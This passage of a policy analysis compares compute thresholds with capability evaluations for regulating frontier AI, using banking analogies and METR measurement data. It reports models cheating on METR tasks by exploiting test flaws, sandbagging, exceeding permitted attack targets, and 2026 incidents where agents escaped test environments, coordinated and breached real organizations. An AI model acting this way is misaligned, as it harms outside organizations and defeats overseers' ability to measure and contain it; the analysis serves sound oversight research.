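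Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In AI 2027, a detailed scenario that forecasters wrote in April 2025, AI progress speeds up sharply. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers compared the scenario with results for GPT-5, released that August. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August, but the actual best was about 75%. It also implied that by the end of 2025 a model would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people four hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from the testing organization METR, gives task lengths at that reliability of about 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 66 minutes for GPT-5.2, the two models in its list from the end of that year.

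On another measure, the same scenario, AI 2027, now looks too slow. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in the period to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi calls this several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. METR's estimate is hard for outsiders to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

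Extrapolating a measured trend has worked better over short periods. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would have grown 2.4-fold in nine months, but one of the lead researchers reported the following January that it had grown about sixfold (METR, 2026), which implies a doubling every three and a half months. Growth still looked exponential, but an error in the doubling time compounds quickly. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives an 11-fold increase and a four-month doubling time gives a 64-fold one.

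A regulator cannot correct forecasts by always adding a margin for faster progress, because the benchmark forecasts underestimated progress while AI 2027's forecasts for 2025 overestimated it.

### METR's 50% time horizon

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model should complete half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, so it indicates how hard the task is and not how long the model works. METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

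P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The curve is so flat that doubling the length of a 12-hour task reduces the chance of success only from 50% to about 40%. Small errors in the measured success rate therefore cause large errors in the estimated horizon. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be nearly 24 hours.

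METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two hours of office work. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the times are closer to those of a new employee than of someone who knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average, and success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

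The scarcity of long tasks limits the measure most. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. Of these, 31 take at least eight hours, but people had been timed completing only five of those 31, and METR estimated the other times. Only 5 of the 228 tasks run 16 hours or longer, and none runs over 30. With the larger collection, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But models improved faster than the collection grew. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

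An analysis that METR (2026) published in March sets out how much other choices matter.

| Source of error or change in method | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| The particular tasks in the collection | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| A different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5% to 10% for other models |
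| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Correcting a modelling mistake | Up to 20% lower |

The last row refers to a penalty in METR's calculations that made every curve too flat. METR removed it on March 3, 2026. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

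Failing easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a model with those results would be better. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which raised the estimate for long tasks. Of the alternatives METR tried, a curve with the same slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, because separate slopes overfitted the data.

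Time horizons are more reliable for tracking progress than for stating what one model can do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One correction, counting people's failed attempts, raised them by 28% to 47%.

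Multiplying task length by the same factor can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for them varies with task length. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but increases steadily after that. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Rapid growth in the horizon may partly reflect task lengths over which difficulty hardly rises.

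### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

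The time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

The highest score is about 24 times the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

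Each way of scoring cheating attempts makes a doubtful assumption. Counting an attempt as a failure implies that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. For some purposes, though, the cheating itself is informative. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know that a model can find and exploit a flaw in the system around it, even if the attempt showed nothing about the model's ordinary programming ability.

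### From test tasks to research work

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measure and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He relies mainly on OpenAI's estimates of how often its AI agents complete its researchers' actual tasks without help. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports that the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

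Naam is right that OpenAI's agents performed well below the level seen in METR's tests. They still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, whereas Opus 4.6, released in February, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in METR's tests. He also says that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. But whether growth has been slow seems to depend on the reliability required. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, and treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's own tests. The same fit gives an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, especially at 80%, where the curve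 has to be extended far below two hours. But they suggest that agents became able to do much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task asks models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks make the test more like real research, but scoring them depends on human judgement, which is slower and less consistent than an automatic check.

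### Decisions under measurement error

Even a large error in a capability estimate matters only if it could change the decision. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, is an example. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, which fitted the earlier trend. In its full report, METR then tried to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might achieve in the next six months and compared that with the abilities needed for a catastrophe. If the horizon doubles every four months, even 350 minutes would grow to only about 16 hours in six months. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement, and it did not need to know which value in the interval was correct to do so.

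This was harder with GPT-5.6 Sol because the range was so wide. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is reasonable when progress is regular, but it means METR used a forecast in place of a measurement, and an evaluator who does this could miss a model that departs from the trend.

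OpenAI made a more cautious decision about cyberattacks. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity roughly when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach this level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1 it designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group can use its full cyber abilities.

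OpenAI thus tightened its controls before it had established that the model was dangerous. The logic resembles a bank supervisor's choice between false alarms and missed failures. If an unnecessary restriction costs F, a missed danger costs M, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is worthwhile when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed danger is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary restriction, a 5% probability of danger is enough to justify a restriction. An imprecise evaluation can support that decision if it can show that the probability is not close to zero. But the rule works only if people roughly agree on the size of both harms, and a developer bears most of the harm from an unnecessary restriction while the public bears much of the harm from a missed danger.

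Developers also control much of the evidence, and they have an interest in reassuring results, as banks do when they assess their own risk. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns against treating the arrangement as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

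### What evaluations detect

Evaluations can reveal differences in capability that a compute tier does not show. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into. One range requires 32 steps to take over a company's network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%. That gain came entirely from inference, so training compute would not reflect it.

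In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 on the larger budget. Mythos Preview may also have used more training compute, so a precise compute figure might have ranked the two models correctly. But a threshold does not distinguish between the models above it, and a regulator could not have learned from any FLOP count that Mythos Preview could finish the attack. The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

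Tests of similar behaviour can rank models differently. OpenAI built one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the AI Security Institute had found the opposite order in a simulation. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers outside its permitted targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The two tests differed in their tasks and safeguards. The institute's test also counted completed attacks, so a model could score higher by being more skilled as well as more willing to exceed its limits. A regulator who had only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra much safer than Sol in this respect.

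An evaluation can also find less danger than benchmark scores suggest. Models answer written biology questions well, which has led to fears that they could help amateurs make biological weapons. In a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

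These percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not detect a moderate effect. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −9 to +6 percentage points. This rules out a large percentage-point increase in novices' success rate, but not a near doubling of that rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

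For mid-2025 models, this study is still better evidence about amateurs than a FLOP count or a written test, because it measured what people could do in a laboratory. But such evidence is slow to collect. The novices did their laboratory work between June and August 2025, and developers had replaced the models the novices used by the time the results came out.

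## Whether the banking result carries over to frontier AI

Among the largest banks in the 2008 crisis, a crude ratio predicted failure better than one with a few fixed risk weights. Whether training compute would have a similar advantage over capability evaluations depends on how closely AI resembles banking in five respects: how many past failures there are to learn from, whether the measure keeps its meaning over time, whether it has any direct effect on safety, what happens when a firm exceeds the threshold, and how easily firms can manipulate the measure.

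### Published comparisons between banks and AI developers

Few writers have drawn the comparison in detail. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) noted that there was little academic discussion of the merits of different regulatory approaches to frontier AI, and Heim and Koessler called the literature on compute thresholds relatively scarce.

Mehta offers the fullest comparison, pairing six parts of Basel III with AI equivalents, and is mainly concerned with risk that firms share. Before 2008, supervisors concentrated on individual banks and missed dangers building up across the system. Mehta sees the same gap in AI, because most tests examine one model at a time, while a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company's own review catches up. Mehta also sides with risk weighting over cruder measures, since the proposal multiplies compute by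 factors for autonomy and reach.

Mehta also lists ways the analogy fails. Investors and lenders continually reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for the dangers of an AI developer's models. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles take years, so supervisors have less time to exercise judgement. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent tool once an AI system with unintended goals has spread. Mehta accepts that ratios and buffers could therefore give false assurance, and proposes testing them in exercises first.

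*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) draws on banking to argue for regulating frontier AI developers as whole entities. American law often regulates financial firms this way because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, so they would base legal duties on a feature of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, instead of the compute used for one model. In one respect, such a threshold is closer to the leverage ratio than a compute tier is, because the ratio uses total assets, which also describe a whole firm.

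The most prominent comparison in 2026 is with an institution, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under government supervision. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says he proposed an AI version in April and that Google adopted the structure in its own framework in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body on July 14. Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal of this kind. Such a body could use compute, evaluations or both as its measure.

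These comparisons do not test whether a crude measure would predict AI harm better than a detailed one. Mehta's paper contains no experiments, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's is a policy argument. Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on its separate conditions.

### The shortage of past failures

Researchers could compare capital ratios because dozens of very large banks failed in the 2008 crisis, and more than 1,000 American banks failed around 1990. AI has no comparable record of severe harms, so nobody can choose a compute threshold by checking it against past failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no finding in machine-learning research shows that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are particularly likely to have catastrophic potential. Most supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, defended that figure only as a rough way to capture the generation of models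 after GPT-4.

A record without disasters provides little reassurance either. If n similar models have run without causing one, a 95% upper limit on the share that would do so is approximately

3 ÷ n

A hundred harmless models therefore rule out only rates of harm above about 3%. The calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the previous hundred. But in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) expect more capable models to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has observed in existing ones.

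Simple rules do best with small samples, so this shortage of data favours compute over formulas that turn test results into a risk score, such as Mehta's, because someone has to estimate the weights from past outcomes. It does not favour compute over a plain test of whether a model can do something dangerous, since such a test measures what the model can do directly. The UK AI Security Institute did not need a history of AI attacks to see that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network, though it would need one to say how much damage that ability will cause.

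A compute tier also brings a model under scrutiny when nobody has identified the danger it poses, whereas evaluators can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. This helps with unknown dangers only if the scrutiny goes beyond a checklist of known ones.

Choosing a simple rule also takes experience. Haldane and Madouros concede that simple rules rely heavily on the judgement of whoever picks them, and use the analogy that an older dog catches a frisbee better than a puppy. Bank supervisors could draw on many past failures when choosing a simple ratio. AI regulators chose compute without that experience, so the bank data support simple measures in general much more than they support compute.

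### Changes in meaning over time

A leverage ratio divides one sum of money by another, so inflation and economic growth largely cancel out. A 4% ratio covers losses of up to 4% of assets in any year. A fixed FLOP figure, by contrast, corresponds to more capable models over time as developers' methods improve.

Measuring a model against its competitors does not solve the problem. Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so the scale changes whenever a more autonomous system is released. A model with half the autonomy of the leading system scores 0.5. If a competitor then releases a system twice as autonomous as the old leader, the model's score falls to 0.25, although the model is as dangerous as before.

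The definition of training compute may also have to change. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which compute should count if models keep learning after release, since counting all the compute used to run them would cover far too many models. They also imagine a developer who finds a more efficient design with the help of a model above the threshold, then uses that design to train a second model below it. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and new training methods would soon raise others.

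Evaluations have the advantage here because the ability to break into a particular kind of network means roughly the same thing from one year to the next, even if the danger it poses changes as defences improve. A test stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, as GPT-6 Astra did with one measure of reasoning, but evaluators can write a harder test of the same ability. Regulators who update a FLOP figure need evaluations to decide what level of danger the new number represents.

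### What equity does that compute does not

Equity absorbs a bank's losses whether or not the leverage ratio predicts failure. A leverage requirement can therefore be worthwhile even if the case that the ratio predicts failure turns out to be weak.

Unlike a bank's equity, compute does not absorb losses. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵ has no extra protection if something goes wrong. With the same methods, the model trained with less compute would usually be slightly less capable, so a strict compute limit could reduce some dangers, but only by limiting the activity, as a cap on a bank's total assets would. The nearest equivalents of equity are safeguards, monitoring, and the ability to shut a system down, and a FLOP count measures none of these.

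Unlike bank capital, neither compute thresholds nor evaluations absorb losses. This removes one of the two reasons for using the leverage ratio, so a compute threshold can be justified only by how well it predicts which models are dangerous. It does not make evaluations better predictors. The lack of a lender of last resort partly favours compute, however, because missing a dangerous model does more harm if nobody can contain the failure afterwards. This strengthens the case for whichever measure misses fewer dangerous models.

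The two rules also affect firms differently. Where a 3% leverage requirement binds, every additional $100 million of assets needs another $3 million of equity. A compute threshold has no effect until a model reaches it, and then a set of duties begins at once. In the EU, a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is presumptively outside the upper tier, while models trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP are both in it. A bank's leverage ratio changes with its assets and equity, whereas a model's compute total usually stays fixed after release.

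For these reasons, the banking evidence gives almost no support for using compute as a continuous limit on danger. It is more relevant to using compute as an alarm, which is how the bank studies used the leverage ratio.

### The cost of manipulating each measure

A developer that wants a low score on an evaluation can do less testing or give the model a smaller inference budget, both of which also save money. Models may also distort the results. Mehta cites experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognized, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

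Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a deeper problem. Rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous property give its developer a reason not to look for that property, or not to disclose it. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the dangers of their models. A bank that reports a low default estimate still has to produce an estimate, but a developer under such a rule might avoid creating the evidence at all.

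A developer can lower its compute figure only by training with less compute or by exploiting the counting rules. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how to count compute leave loopholes, and say that the rules should avoid discouraging work that reduces risk. For example, if safety training counts towards the total, a developer just below the threshold could stay there by doing less of it.

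Developers can lower their reported compute only so far through creative counting. A 29% reduction, as large as the German banks achieved in their default estimates, would bring a model below 10²⁵ FLOP only if its true total were under about 1.4 × 10²⁵. A developer whose model used several times the threshold would need more efficient training methods, which take research to develop. Compute is therefore harder to manipulate than an evaluation that the developer runs itself, at least for models well above the threshold. The difference would be smaller if an outside evaluator had full access to the model.

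### Incidents in 2026 as outcome data

In 2026, AI agents from several companies gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during research or security tests. These incidents are the nearest thing to a set of failures for checking the two measures, although none was the kind of catastrophe that compute thresholds are meant to prevent.

The table draws mainly on Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs is a technology company in New York.

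| Developer | Models involved | How they reached the internet | Organizations breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Escaped from the test environment | Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal test model | A configuration error | Three unnamed organizations |
| Meta | Reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | A configuration error | One unnamed organization |

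Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* adds that Google, too, has acknowledged an incident and traced it to a misconfigured test. In the OpenAI attack, roughly 700 agents used an internal software registry as a message board to coordinate. OpenAI later looked for other cases, and by September 26 it had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected.

A compute tier would have pointed regulators to the right companies. All four developers almost certainly train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and they are among the few that can afford to exceed 10²⁶. But almost any other measure of size would have worked too. For example, a list of AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have included the same four. The incidents therefore do not show that compute is a better indicator of danger than other measures of size.

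Compute tiers could not have ranked models within the same tier, and the companies have not published exact compute figures. Even exact figures might not have shown which model was less careful. Lupa.cz's *I Anthropicu omylem "utekly" AI modely na internet a hackly několik firem*, a Czech news report, says that Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that it was probably on the open internet, while the internal test model stopped when it realized it had left the test environment. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* describes the model that stopped as Anthropic's latest. If that model used at least as much compute as Opus 4.7, a ranking by compute would have placed it level with or above Opus 4.7, even though it acted more carefully.

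A test of hacking skill would have had difficulty too. The internal model used familiar techniques, including one that enters database commands into a website's input fields. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package under a name from the test's instructions, and 15 systems downloaded it in about an hour. Differences in skill mattered less in these cases than whether the machines had an internet connection and whether the model stopped when it should have. Ability mattered more in the OpenAI case, because OpenAI's models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Anthropic drew the same distinction, calling its own incidents a containment failure.

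The incidents also show how a risk weight can understate risk. In Mehta's formula, a powerful model in a sealed environment has a reach close to zero, so its overall score is also close to zero. Yet these breaches began in environments that the developers believed were sealed. The equivalent in banking would be a bank taking its largest loss on an asset with a risk weight of 0%. Mehta anticipates this problem and adds a small minimum reach for very capable models, but nobody has the data to say how large that minimum should be.

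### Selection bias in the incidents

The companies in this sample are also among those that test their models most and disclose most about them. A small developer whose agent broke into a website might never notice, or might keep quiet. Horne reports that Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Lupa.cz, that review covered more than 141,000 test runs. Reuters reports that two of the three organizations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Without OpenAI's announcement, the data might have shown no incidents at Anthropic.

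Calculating a hit rate is therefore impossible, because it would require knowing about the incidents at developers below the threshold. Even if the four companies were a random sample, flagging all four would be consistent with a true hit rate of only 40%. The four cases are also not independent. Irregular, an outside security firm, worked on the tests behind both the Anthropic and Meta incidents, and both began with configuration errors in those tests. Mehta lists shared evaluation suites and common tool suppliers among the connections through which trouble can spread between developers, and no measure of a single model would reveal them.

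The incident rate depends heavily on the conditions of the test. Anthropic's three cases amount to about one in 47,000 runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, in a study by the UK AI Security Institute. We cannot attribute this difference to the models without knowing how often each set of runs gave them a route to the internet. IBM's experts also say that researchers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their normal safeguards, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

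The incidents are useful for finding weaknesses in containment, but as a comparison of compute with evaluations they are close to uninformative.

### The cost of misses and false alarms

Even without outcome data, regulators can ask how much worse missing a dangerous model would have to be than a false alarm for one measure to be preferable. Suppose 3 of 20 new models are dangerous. A compute tier flags 12 models, including all 3 dangerous ones, so it produces 9 false alarms. Evaluations flag 4 models, including 2 of the dangerous ones, so they produce 2 false alarms and miss one dangerous model.

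Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The compute tier costs 9F and the evaluations cost 2F + M, so compute is the better filter if

M > 7F

The evaluations would score narrowly better, at −0.27 against −0.24, under the bank study's loss function, which weights the two error rates equally. With 17 harmless models and 3 dangerous ones, this gives a miss only about 5.7 times the weight of a false alarm.

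The cost of a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Suppose failing to flag a dangerous model costs $1 billion, inspecting a harmless model costs $5 million, and delaying a harmless model's release for six months costs $500 million. For now, assume that either response prevents the harm from any dangerous model that is flagged.

| What a flag triggers | Cost with the compute tier | Cost with evaluations | Cost with no rule |
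|---|---|---|---|
| An inspection | $45 million | $1,010 million | $3,000 million |
| A six-month restriction | $4,500 million | $2,000 million | $3,000 million |

When a flag leads only to an inspection, the compute tier is far better because it misses nothing and its nine false alarms cost little. If a flag leads to a restriction, the compute tier is worse than having no rule, because restricting nine harmless models costs more than the harm from all three dangerous ones. The two measures break even when a false alarm costs about $143 million. If a miss cost $10 billion instead, the compute tier would be better even with a six-month restriction, because a miss would then cost 20 times as much as a false alarm.

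An inspection, however, may fail to find the danger. If it finds a dangerous model only a fraction q of the time, the condition becomes

M > 7F ÷ q

If inspections find half the dangers, a miss has to be worse than 14 false alarms before compute is preferable. Inspections can also cause harm, since the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Haldane and Madouros describe a similar problem in medicine, where doctors who fear a misdiagnosis send patients to hospital and expose them to infections.

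The cost of testing, however, favors the compute threshold. The evaluations in the example require testing all 20 models, but the table includes only the costs that arise after a model is flagged. If each test cost as much as an inspection, testing 20 models would cost more than inspecting the 12 above the compute threshold, and compute would be the cheaper filter even if a miss cost nothing.

The result depends most on the assumption that all three dangerous models are above the compute threshold. If more efficient training puts one of them below it, the compute tier and the evaluations each miss one dangerous model, but the compute tier still produces seven more false alarms. Evaluations are then better on mistakes alone, however harmful a miss is, and only the expense of testing all 20 models could still justify choosing the compute tier.

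## Rules that combine compute with other information

In the example of 20 models, the compute tier lost its advantage once a dangerous model fell below it, and evaluations were expensive because someone had to test every model. A regulator can try to avoid both problems by using compute for one part of a decision and other information for the rest. Ansari finds that researchers increasingly tend to regard compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen but not a complete system of rules. The other information might be rivals' compute, the developer's size or the results of evaluations. Some duties can also apply whatever the evaluations find.

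### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because training runs keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

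They also considered a moving threshold. In their example, the regulator finds the largest training run so far. For the next three months, extra reporting duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. The table shows their median forecasts for both kinds of threshold.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
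| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵, 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, and 7 to 35 within a factor of ten of the largest. The first two rows are running totals, while the third counts only one year's models, so comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives about 48 new models above 10²⁵ in 2028, roughly three times as many as the moving threshold would cover.

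A rough version of the calculation shows why the third row is so stable:

N ≈ 0.9 ÷ (s × r)

Here N is the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest, which together use about 90% of training compute. The largest model's share of all training compute is s, and r is the average size of the N models as a fraction of the largest. Kumar and Manning assume a range for s with 16% in the middle. If model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, r is 0.39. With these values, N is between 14 and 15. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so its growth does not change N. But if more companies trained models at the frontier and s fell to 5%, N would be about 46. The forecast is stable because Kumar and Manning assume the same range of s for every year from 2025 to 2028. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator should expect the number to vary.

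To apply a moving threshold, a developer has to know how much compute its largest rival has used, and the leading developers rarely publish this. Suppose outsiders estimate the largest run at between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that run is then between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and a developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ cannot tell whether the rule applies. The regulator can solve this by collecting the figures confidentially and publishing the threshold every three months. Rounding the threshold would prevent others from multiplying it by ten to find the leader's exact compute. Changes to the threshold between planning and release are less of a problem, because the largest run to date can only grow. A model below the threshold when its developer plans it will still be below it on release, unless the developer uses more compute than planned or the regulator corrects an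 earlier overestimate.

A moving threshold's more serious weakness is that it measures rank, as Mehta's autonomy score does. If five companies have each trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a sixth then uses 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶. The first five could then release more models of the same size without extra duties, although those models would be just as dangerous. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. A threshold that follows the frontier can still serve as a warning of new abilities, but it does less to control known ones.

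The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for yearly recommendations on how to define a frontier model, which is a slower version of a moving threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The legislature removed that power.

### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law classify companies instead of models. Their trigger is $1 billion in spending on research and development of broadly capable AI, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. To apply it, a regulator needs the company's accounts and spending plans, but no FLOP count. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this trigger would need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their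 models.

Their main argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together as one powerful system, with each model below the compute threshold. It might also have one model that is skilled at acting autonomously and another, much weaker one that has dangerous biological information, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. Duties placed on the company can cover all these cases. They also remove the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, since the company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

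A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, as they do in banking. They also argue that evasion would be obvious because the United States has so few frontier developers, by their estimate five to ten.

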